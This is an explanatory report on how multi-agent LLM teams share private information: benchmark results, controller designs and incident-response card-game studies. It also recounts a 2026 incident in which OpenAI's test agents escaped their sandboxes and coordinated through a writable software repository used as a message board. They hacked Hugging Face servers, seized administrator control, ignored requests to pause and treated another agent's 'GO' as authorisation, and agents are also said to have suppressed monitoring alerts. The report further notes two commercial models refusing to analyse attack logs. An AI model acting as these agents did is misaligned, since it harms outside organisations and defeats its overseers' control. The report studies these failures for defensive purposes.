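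Two other remedies had mixed results. An extra agent that summarised each round brought Gemini-2.5-Flash to 71.3% but GPT-4.1 to only 24.1%, since a summary can contain only what an agent has already said. On a smaller set of tasks, telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same instruction cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, so forced disagreement can evidently disrupt a group that was already sharing information well.

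A short procedure improved accuracy for all three models tested with it. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives a reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

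These gains are probably overstated, because the baseline scores are oddly low. Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55.0% on the full benchmark, and Li and colleagues chose 15 of the 18 tasks at random. Either the sample was unusually hard or the baseline runs differed in some other way. Measured against 55.0%, the procedure would still have raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score, but by about 18 points instead of 55.

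### Choosing who speaks and what to ask

Babu and colleagues, whose paper dates from August 2026, added a controller that manages the discussion without knowing any private facts. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The controller measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, and whether the last message added anything new.
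3. It chooses one of four moves: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for new evidence, or bring in an agent that has said little.
4. It gives the first two moves to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the last two to the agent that has spoken least.

On HiddenBench, groups that took turns averaged 26% across 12 models, and groups with the best controller averaged 83%. That controller followed fixed rules and did slightly better than versions that used a language model or a small trained network. Groups with the best controller also beat single agents that had all the facts, by 13 points on average. A single agent can overlook something in a long list, whereas agents in a discussion take up the facts one at a time.

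Every agent also gets to speak when agents take turns, so the improvement must come largely from what the controller asks. When it requests evidence, it tells an agent to give a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned, which comes close to telling the agent that the others don't know everything it knows.

*Consilience* also offers a statistical guarantee that limits how often its controller will propose a poor move. Before each move, the software tries out every available option, measures how much each improves the discussion, and rejects the controller's proposal if it falls too far short of the best. The guarantee applies to one round at a time and relies on the controller's own measure of a good discussion, so it does not ensure that the final answer is right. On the same 12 models, the rule-based controller averaged 82% without this check, so the resource-intensive trial runs added almost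 nothing to accuracy.

The gains were smaller on a second set of tasks about group travel. Uncontrolled discussion reached 50% there, and the best controller reached 67%.

### From puzzles to security incidents

HiddenBench's 30.1% figure applies to cases where the obvious reading of the evidence is wrong. The benchmark's shared facts are designed to mislead, and the researchers discarded 143 of the 200 generated tasks because they didn't fit that pattern. In many real incidents the obvious reading is right, so the figure doesn't measure how often a security team would miss an attack.

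However, an attacker can try to make the shared evidence misleading. A noisy attack on a company's website would give all its security agents the same explanation for the day's problems, while only one agent would know about each sign of a quieter theft. The stolen-password case is different because the shared evidence points to nothing. The three monitoring agents therefore have no reason to start a discussion, whereas the village leaders know that they have a decision to make.

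Real evidence also comes in much larger amounts. An agent in the evacuation task has only one private fact, so disclosing everything is easy. The monitoring agents could share all 30 of the unusual events they record in a day, but they couldn't paste their raw logs into a conversation. They have to choose well what to share from those logs, a skill that agents don't need in the forced-disclosure test.

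Better sharing can't help a team when no agent has looked for the evidence. *SecRespond*, a test from July 2026, gave 23 models the disk contents and security alerts of ten compromised machines. The models reliably found the problems that alerts exposed but struggled to search the disks for intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and repaired everything on any machine.

Most of the models in HiddenBench have since been superseded, but the gap persists in newer models. In tests by Babu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 43.1% when the agents took turns, 95.4% when they had all the facts, and 100% with the rule-based controller. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026) still describes current agents as unreliable at combining what they have separately observed.

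#### A right answer from a wrong picture

HiddenBench scores one decision per task, but a security team makes many decisions from the same picture of events. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored the decision and the picture separately, using tasks from healthcare and disaster response. When all the facts were reliable but divided among agents, the accuracy of the shared picture fell by about 34% compared with a system that had all the information, while the share of correct decisions fell by only 7% to 12%.

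With false information added, the teams made the right decision 64.7% of the time but scored 43.1% on the accuracy of their final picture of the situation. A rescue team might correctly answer a question about the north side of a city while keeping a false report about the east side, which would mislead it later. When Wan and colleagues had models write broader clinical plans from pictures that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct facts. A security team could similarly isolate the right server but later clear an infected one because it had kept a false report.

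A single shared record does not necessarily solve this. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), most multi-agent systems that sort security alerts already let every agent read and write the same context. The paper cites studies in which agents conformed to earlier answers and early errors spread through the shared record. Those studies used general reasoning tasks, but security agents that can read another agent's verdict before examining the evidence may also simply agree with it.

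### Incident response as a card game

Two studies come closer to security work by having agents play Backdoors & Breaches, a card game for training incident responders. An agent called the captain knows four hidden cards, one for each stage of a break-in. Five defenders have ten turns to uncover them. Each turn, they agree on an investigative procedure, such as reviewing firewall logs, and roll a 20-sided die. Some procedures add 3 to the roll, and a total of 11 or more succeeds. A successful roll reveals a hidden card if the procedure can detect it.

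The first study, *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models* (Zefang Liu, 2024), used software called AutoBnB to compare six teams running on GPT-4o. The teams had a leader, decided jointly, or mixed experienced members with beginners. Each of these three structures had one version with generalists and one with specialists. Each team won between 12 and 14 of its 20 games.

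Liu attributes the best results to clear leadership and weaker ones to specialists' differing views, but the scores are too close to rank the teams. If two equally good teams played 20 games each and won 26 in total, their wins would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 12 about three-quarters of the time. It would take about 360 games per team to distinguish a 70% win rate from a 60% one. Many games also had no proper ending. Leaderless generalists won 13 games and lost only one, but five others were invalid and one turned out to be an authorised test.

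Because of the dice, a team's structure can have little effect on how often it wins. A team that always chose a useful procedure would win about 83% of games if it needed to roll 11 or more, and 97% if it could always add 3 to its roll. The six teams together won 87% of the games that ended in a win or a loss (79 of 91).

#### Adding outside information

The second study, *AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025), let the captain search a collection of documents after a failed attempt and pass the results to the defenders. There were two collections, one of 125 technical web pages and one of 100 incident reports. The study tested eight kinds of team, including two whose members argued with each other's proposals, and each kind played 30 games per condition.

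| Team | No documents | Technical pages | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with generalists | 20.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Leader with specialists | 30.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Generalists, no leader | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Specialists, no leader | 26.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Generalists with beginners | 23.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Specialists with beginners | 30.0% | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Arguing generalists | 23.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
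| Arguing specialists | 30.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |

Every team won more often with documents. The overall win rate rose from 27% to 44% with technical pages and 54% with incident reports. The leader with generalists improved from 20% to 60%, a gap too large to attribute to chance, which would produce one that size about three times in 1,000. But this team also had the lowest score without documents, so part of its 40-point gain, compared with an average of 27, may be due to bad luck in that first score.

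Without documents, the teams differed by at most four wins in 30 games, so the documents made more difference than the team's structure. The game's set-up also made more difference than structure, since teams of the same kinds had won 60% to 70% of their games in the first study. Liu and Anwar used 46 attack cards instead of the first study's 32 and left out the random events.

A language model wrote the fictional incident reports from the game's own cards, describing which procedures uncovered which kinds of attack. The reports did not use the same combinations of cards as the test games, but a defender could still learn from them which procedures to use for each kind of attack, so the collection worked partly as a guide to the game.

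The captain's searches may also have given away the answer. The captain knew the hidden cards, and after a failed attempt the software prompted it to search with keywords from the scenario. In a game based on a real break-in at the clothing company The North Face, a search "surfaced evidence of credential stuffing" (trying passwords stolen elsewhere), which was one of the hidden cards. Old documents can't contain evidence about the game in progress, so the captain's query probably pointed to that card. Letting the defenders write the queries would show how much of the gain remains without the captain's knowledge.

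Neither study tests the pooling of private facts, because all the defenders talk in one group chat and learn the result of every procedure together. Changing the structure changed the agents' roles but not what they could read. In the experiment that split harmful tasks among specialists, structure also determined who could see the purpose of the work, and the differences between structures were much larger. The card games therefore don't show that structure is unimportant when it controls access to information.

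### No channel, an unused channel or an ignored message

A team can fail to recognise an attack even when its members have recorded it. The agents may have no channel that can carry the necessary fact, they may have one but not use it for that fact, or the receiver may ignore the fact. Chu and Shen (2026) tested similar failures separately in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*

Agents that share only their estimates can fail to pool what they know, even when each estimate is correct. Suppose one agent knows which of two computers an employee normally uses, another knows which of the two the employee's password was used on, and each computer is equally likely in both cases. Each agent will correctly report a 50% chance of a mismatch, whichever computer it knows about. They learn nothing from exchanging these estimates but could settle the question by exchanging the computers' names. In a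 comparable task about matching orders to products, Chu and Shen's agents were right in 44 of 60 cases when software combined their estimates and in all 60 when a model received the underlying facts.

Agents can pool what they know by sharing only their probability estimates when each agent's evidence is informative on its own. For example, three agents might each read an independent sensor that is 70% reliable. If faults are as common as not and all three sensors report one, each agent should estimate a 70% chance of a fault. Multiplying their odds gives (7/3)³ = 12.7 to 1, or 93%. A security agent can therefore safely reduce some findings to a score, but not findings whose meaning depends on a match with another agent's records.

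In HiddenBench, agents mostly fail because they don't use a communication channel that would work. Chu and Shen observed the same failure in a task where one agent held a table of repair decisions and another knew which entry they needed. Agents running on Google's Gemma did not ask for the entry in 32 of 50 exchanges, so the agent with the table had to guess what to send. Agents can also withhold opinions. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compared agents' public answers with their private ones and found that discussion helped less when agents withheld disagreement.

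The main problem in the 1,620 experiments of *Silo-Bench* (2026) was that agents actively exchanged information but consistently failed to combine what they received. This seems to conflict with the forced-disclosure results from HiddenBench. One likely reason for the difference is that the evacuation task requires only a few short inferences from 11 facts, while other tasks require more reasoning. When Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 coded entries, it found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room to reason, it found the right entry in all 25.

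The remedies can work against each other. Telling agents to share more helps if they have been silent, but it gives an overloaded receiver even more to ignore. An operator who wants to know which problem a team had can check in this order:

1. Give one agent all the team's records and ask what happened. If it also misses the attack, better communication alone would probably not have helped.
2. If it finds the attack, look for the decisive facts in the messages that the team exchanged. If they are missing, check whether the message format could have carried them. If not, the team had no adequate channel. If so, it had one and didn't use it.
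3. If the facts did reach the agent that made the decision, that agent ignored or misread them.

In the stolen-password case, the channel went unused if an agent was free to include names but told the orchestrator only "ten unusual logins, low severity." If all three reports had named the same employee and the orchestrator had still closed the case, it would have ignored the evidence. The single-agent check is less reliable when the records are long, because that agent may overlook something too. The operator should therefore let it reason at length before concluding that the records lacked the evidence.

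## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents exercises in exploiting software flaws. Some of the exercises were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for help outside. OpenAI found that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. SGGP's Vietnamese news report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* says Hugging Face has confirmed that the agents also got into five customer datasets.

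OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and without the internet, but the isolation failed. The agents acquired an unplanned shared memory through an internal software repository. The people who could have stopped them, by contrast, had the relevant facts divided among several teams at OpenAI and, later, between two companies.

### A repository that agents could write to

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could use a computer without affecting anything outside. Many tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch it from Artifactory, a repository program it hosted itself. Many sandboxes used the same repository and login. Agents could write to the repository as well as read it, so it could serve as a shared memory.

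On 12 May, an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and, over time, added their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these exchanges often began with an agent leaving a note as external memory. A second agent would find the note, realise that it was not alone, and reply in the same place. An agent's private notes can therefore become messages if it keeps them where other agents can read them.

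The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The 1,200 were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

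### Discoveries and goals that passed between agents

Without a lasting store, what an isolated agent has learned is lost when its run ends. The board let agents pass on their knowledge. About ten hours after the main board began, the agent that had started it gave a dossier of its unfinished work to a new agent with the same task. METR estimates that this successor wrote about 10% of the work assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

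Some agents' environments also reset mid-run, which returned the agents' own memory to an earlier state. Their messages stayed on the board, where the agents could find them again.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and it posted them for the others. OpenAI started further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the board could use everything the earlier ones had posted. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files were about the attack.

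Pooling matters most when an attack needs several discoveries. Suppose it needs three, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a 1 in 1 billion chance of making all three, and the chance that at least one of 1,200 such agents does so is about 1 in 830,000. If the agents post what they find to the board, each discovery has a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) of appearing there, and there is a 34% chance that all three do. These figures assume that the discoveries are independent. In practice, an agent that has made one is better placed to make the next, so the advantage of pooling is smaller.

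The agents did not need the board for every step. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work had already found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that single agents probably couldn't have, but finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

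Goals also passed between agents. One agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no power to authorise it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Others refused, and a few posted objections. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents on permitted tasks, which may be why the agents gave so much weight to each other's messages, but METR did not investigate this.

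On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator control.

### The outage of 4 July

OpenAI's research depended on the repository. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from agents made it unavailable. While staff were restoring it the next day, they noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had taken administrator control of the repository. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

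This was a single point of failure in the ordinary sense that it could break. Agents doing legitimate work presumably lost their source of software along with the agents causing the load, though OpenAI gives no figure for the lost work. The outage may also have helped staff discover sooner that agents had administrator control, which the agents had gained on 26 June, nine days before the discovery.

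The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect, but by 8 July the agents had a new one. The rebuild also did not remove what the research model had already learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents were using the first board, and later found that the training had, in rare cases, rewarded improvised communication. OpenAI thinks this probably made the repository a more obvious place for agents to leave messages. Because a copy of the old storage was preserved, the clean-up did not destroy the evidence.

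### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's response was outside the agreed scope of METR's investigation, so the following sequence rests mainly on OpenAI's own account.

| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account does not say |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents in a cyber evaluation were scanning the internal network and using the repository as a message board | Advised that the evaluation need not stop |
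| 5 July | Leaders of OpenAI's incident response | Someone had taken administrator control of the repository | Had it rebuilt; evaluations resumed two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI attacker had reached internal data and credentials | Published a notice |
| 17 July | OpenAI | What Hugging Face had announced | Asked whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | Accounts linked to the repository were behaving unusually, apparently because of a cyber evaluation | Began stopping the evaluation |
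| 20 July | Both companies | The same credentials appeared in both investigations | Connected the two cases |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI was asking about the attack as a worried customer on 17 July. It did not know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the evidence, and the public on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the attack, so its ten days are mostly time when OpenAI did not know it had anything to tell.

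The two companies connected their investigations almost by accident. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises what happened next, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Hugging Face replied that the credentials had already been revoked, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's repository and the same account on the outside service. A few short identifiers were enough to link the two cases, as they would have been in the stolen-password example.

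### Whether earlier sharing would have helped

The decision to restart the evaluations on 7 July provides the best case for sharing information. The response leaders knew someone had taken over the repository. The on-call responders had learned eight days earlier that agents were exchanging messages in it, and another team had seen forbidden internet access in May. OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the messages were not apparent to the leaders at the time.

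The events so far are documented, but it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the leaders would have acted differently with all the facts. Together, the facts show agents cooperating across separate tests, reaching the internet and seizing shared machines. Leaders who knew all this would have had good reason to keep the evaluations off for longer, or at least to watch the rebuilt repository for new messages. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the restart.

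The decision of 27 June is evidence for a different explanation, that people saw the signs and misjudged them. The responders had already connected the alert to the evaluation and the message board, but they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also stresses how early the company had relevant information. Passing a fact to the right people achieves little if they decide it doesn't matter, as some agent teams did in earlier experiments.

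However, the responders had only part of the evidence on 27 June. Agents had gained administrator control the day before, and OpenAI's wording implies that nobody found this until 5 July. The responders may also have lacked the background to interpret what they saw. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later saw the cause as models resorting to unintended strategies on hard tasks. A specialist in model behaviour might see a reason to stop in notes between agents in a closed test that a security specialist might regard as odd but harmless.

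If so, the misjudgement arose partly because the people who saw the messages were not the ones best able to interpret them. This is speculative, because OpenAI describes those who saw the board in late May only as "an internal team." If that team included specialists in model behaviour, telling more such specialists might have changed little.

Sharing information on 17 July might have protected OpenAI, though it could no longer have shortened the attack on Hugging Face, which had cut the agents off on 13 July. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. If the two companies had matched their findings on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation two days before the agents gained that control.

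It is uncertain whether a match was possible so early. OpenAI had not yet found the Hugging Face credentials, and the published accounts do not show when Hugging Face first noticed the name of OpenAI's repository. Hugging Face's own understanding of the attack was also incomplete. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face was still assessing the effects on customers and partners when it issued its first notice. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected part of it on 30 July.

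Some of the evidence did not reach anyone in time because OpenAI did not run its automatic monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Even a correct alert might have received the same response as the one on 27 June.

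Sharing the facts before 7 July would therefore probably have helped most, but only if someone who received them had the authority and a clear duty to stop the run.

### The agents' messages as evidence

The store that helped the attackers also preserved much of the evidence against them. OpenAI copied the main board on 20 July. METR identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from its roughly 1.2 million entries, many of which were fragments of files. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators could follow a discovery from one run to the next by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Without the messages, many of the transcripts would have looked like separate cases of misbehaviour.

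The board also filled gaps in the agents' transcripts. Resets had removed some recent activity from many of them, but the messages on the board remained. METR checked 100 randomly chosen messages against the transcripts and concluded that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

But the agents under investigation could write to the repository that held this evidence. On 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had administrator control of the cluster running it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR saw no successful deletion, but its transcripts only go up to 13 July, so it cannot rule one out. A separate log that the agents could not change would have removed this doubt.

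METR's team of three also had just six days at OpenAI and could read only a small part of the transcripts themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the team sometimes caught late, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not notice any deliberate deception but is not confident that it would have. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of why particular agents acted as they did.

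Hugging Face had its own record of more than 17,000 events. According to Tom's Hardware, the company first tried to analyse the logs with two of Anthropic's commercial models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech report, adds that Hugging Face ran the model on its own systems, so the attack data and the credentials in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face now advises other companies to test and prepare a capable model of this kind before an incident.

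### Changes at OpenAI and later events

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The company then removed Artifactory, the shared store, from this research environment. It is moving high-risk work into more strongly isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, and says it will isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services that agents can still reach.

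METR found that agents had also passed files to each other through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, so removing one repository does not solve the whole problem. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Any service that one agent can write to and another can read could serve the same purpose, so a company would have to check all of them. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help where agents still find a way to communicate.

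The changes to incident response cover how decisions are made as well as how information is shared. Unauthorised coordination between agents will become one of the triggers for escalation. New rules will specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the monitors' most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

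Such a rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. By OpenAI's timeline, agents were reading a collection of 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and had full control of an underlying machine at 15:59. If the rule had applied and the page had gone out immediately, the pause would have come by about 12:33.

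The rule might also have stopped the run on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and someone has to decide which alerts those are. The advice to let the evaluation continue suggests that the responders did not regard that alert as severe.

OpenAI was also slow to inform some organisations outside the company. Its models had entered several Australian government websites without permission during training in June. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner. It is setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend, by the end of the year, better ways to report incidents. It has also paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, until stricter safeguards are ready.

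California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to SGGP, relaying NBC News, the complaint says OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public.

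According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which the new response rules depend on.

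No court has yet ruled on the allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* summarises one as a claim that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Evidence about who received the findings of late May and 27 June could show whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them.

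## Shared memory with access rules and records of origin

The agents that attacked Hugging Face built their shared memory in a software repository, where any of them could post and no rule determined whose messages had authority. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) propose a store that attaches such rules to every entry. They built the design into MemClaw, a live memory service, and tested it there.

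### What the store records about each entry

An entry has five parts: the agent that wrote it, its content, who may read it, its place in time, and where the information came from. The readers can be one agent, a team, an organisation, or a group defined by a special policy. Each agent also has a trust level. At level 0 it can only read, at level 1 it can write within its own team, at level 2 it can read other teams' entries, and at level 3 it can write to them.

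MemClaw identifies the writer by its access key and discards any name the agent supplies. An attacker who controls an agent can therefore write only under that agent's name, unless the attacker has also stolen another agent's key.

When an agent asks a question, the design calls for five steps:

1. A search finds entries similar in meaning to the question.
2. The software removes those the agent may not read.
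3. It sorts out which of the remaining entries are current.
4. It attaches the record of each entry's origin.
5. It ranks the entries and delivers them.

An ordinary searchable store performs little more than the first and last steps. In this design, a correction is a new entry that links to the one it replaces. The software marks the old entry as outdated but keeps it, so an investigator can still see what information the team had on record when it acted.

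Entries also link to the earlier entries they draw on. These links address what Bhattarai and Vu call "provenance laundering," in which a speculation in one document becomes a stated fact in a summary and then a premise in a recommendation, looking more certain at each step. Anyone who can follow the links back can see that the claim began as speculation.

### The ArgusFleet test

Margalit and colleagues wrote a test program, ArgusFleet, that sends MemClaw the kinds of requests agents would send. No language model decided what to store or what to do with it, so the test measures the service and not the agents' judgement. The main results from 30 May 2026 follow.

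| What the test checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Searches that returned an entry meant for someone else | 72 of 164 |
| Searches that missed an entry the reader was entitled to see | 4 of 28 |
| Chains of four linked entries that the program could trace back, with the right writers | 50 of 50 |
| Pairs of conflicting entries in which MemClaw stored both | 90 of 200 |
| Stored pairs in which the newer entry replaced the older | 90 of 90 |
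| New entries that teammates found within 30 seconds | 117 of 120 |
| New entries that agents on other teams found | 0 of 80 |

The first two rows come from a test with 24 simulated agents in four teams. One agent in each team stored two secrets, one for its team and one for itself, and the program then searched for every secret on behalf of every agent. The filter that should have limited each search to one team failed, which produced 72 wrong results. These results broke no permission, because the program's key was allowed to read the whole organisation's entries.

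That failure is hard to reconcile with the zero in the last row. Only 20 of the 164 searches came from teammates of a secret's owner, so even if all 20 returned the secret, at least 52 of the 144 searches from other teams did too. The study doesn't explain why agents on other teams found nothing in 80 attempts, so the zero is weak evidence that team boundaries keep secrets out of other teams' search results.

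A more serious fault appeared when an agent asked for an entry by its identifier. MemClaw identified the agent correctly but checked only that it belonged to the right organisation, so an agent at trust level 1 could read another team's entry. The operators fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, which did not cover searches, all 36 forbidden requests failed and all 36 permitted ones succeeded. Unlike Moltbook, which had no access rules on its rows, MemClaw had the right rule but did not apply it to requests by identifier.

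In the test of corrections, when MemClaw stored both of two conflicting statements, it always marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But it rejected 206 of the 400 statements as near-duplicates before checking for conflicts. Some of these rejections were due to repetitive test sentences. The rest point to a real weakness, because a correction often differs from the error by a single word. If "Laptop 212 is clean" is already stored, for example, a program that compares sentences may reject the correction "Laptop 212 is infected" as a near-duplicate. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for conflicts first, but they have not tested the change.

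The perfect score for tracing origins shows only that MemClaw keeps the links it receives, because ArgusFleet supplied the link from each entry to its predecessor. If a language model supplied the links instead, it might leave some out or get them wrong.

New entries became available after a median of 0.83 seconds, about as long as a search takes. Storing an entry took longer, with a median of 1.8 seconds, and under heavy load the slowest 1% of writes took more than 19 seconds. Agents write most during an attack, so an agent that waits for confirmation before acting could be delayed when it most needs to respond quickly.

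Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their own service, with one customer account and no rival system for comparison. To their credit, they published the logs and reported their own faults. None of the tests involved a planted entry or a hostile agent.

### A laptop isolated and then reconnected

Agents that act at the same time can make mistakes even when their shared store has perfect access rules. Suppose the network agent in the four-agent security team is responsible for reconnecting any healthy laptop that drops off the network.

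| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The network agent reads the list of laptops, which describes laptop 212 as clean |
| 10:00:05 | The computer agent finds malware on laptop 212, isolates it and records this in the shared store |
| 10:00:20 | The network agent notices that laptop 212 is offline, relies on the list it has read, and reconnects it |
| 10:00:22 | The network agent records "Laptop 212: clean, connected" |

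Nobody deceived either agent, and both had permission for everything they did. The store was correct from 10:00:05 until the last step, when the network agent's entry replaced the true one because it was newer.

In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* observed that nobody had formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory. It divides the problem into when and in what order new entries become visible to other agents, and how an agent should handle stale or conflicting entries. Making entries visible sooner would not have helped with laptop 212, because the network agent didn't check again.

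*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (June 2026), by Khan, an independent researcher, treats the problem formally. It divides an agent's operation into reading, generating and writing. If an agent reads an entry at time *r* and commits its result at time *w*, a "stale generation" occurs when another agent writes a different value to that entry between *r* and *w*. Here, *r* is 10:00:00, *w* is 10:00:20, and the other agent writes at 10:00:05.

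Databases have long had a similar problem, and Khan claims no new theory of it. The problem is worse for agents because a model may take seconds or minutes to generate its plan, and because an agent's action, such as a payment or an email, may be impossible to undo. Khan's catalogue also covers agents that rely on a plan another agent has withdrawn, or on a tool that is no longer available.

One remedy is locking, which stops others from changing an entry until the agent that read it has finished. In Khan's tests, locking raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other is to check, just before the agent commits, whether anything it read has changed, and to restart the agent if so. This increased token use by about 8% in one kind of task, with no clear increase in the others.

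Khan's computer-checked proofs show that both methods prevent stale generation if a model always gives the same output for the same input, which ordinary use doesn't guarantee. Without protection, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions in three kinds of task, but Khan designed the two extreme cases, so these figures don't show how common it is in practice. The evidence that such faults occur outside the laboratory is a related fault in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, where one update could silently erase another.

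Locking would suit the security team poorly, because the computer agent would have to wait until 10:00:20 to isolate an infected laptop. Checking the record's version works better, provided the check comes before the reconnection itself and not just before the note about it. If the record for laptop 212 was at version 7 when the network agent read it, the agent's reconnection command can include the condition "only if still version 7." The isolation creates version 8, so the program that controls connections rejects the command. Isolating a laptop needs no such condition, because a mistaken isolation usually does less damage than a mistaken reconnection.

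The team also needs a better way to resolve conflicting entries than keeping the newest one. *LatticeMind* (2026) keeps incompatible claims side by side and records each claim's status and which claims have replaced others. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a system in which one manager agent makes all changes. That prevents agents from overwriting each other's entries, but it adds a single point of failure. A narrower rule would be enough for isolated machines, allowing only the computer agent or a member of staff to declare one clean.

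#### Whether anyone read the correction

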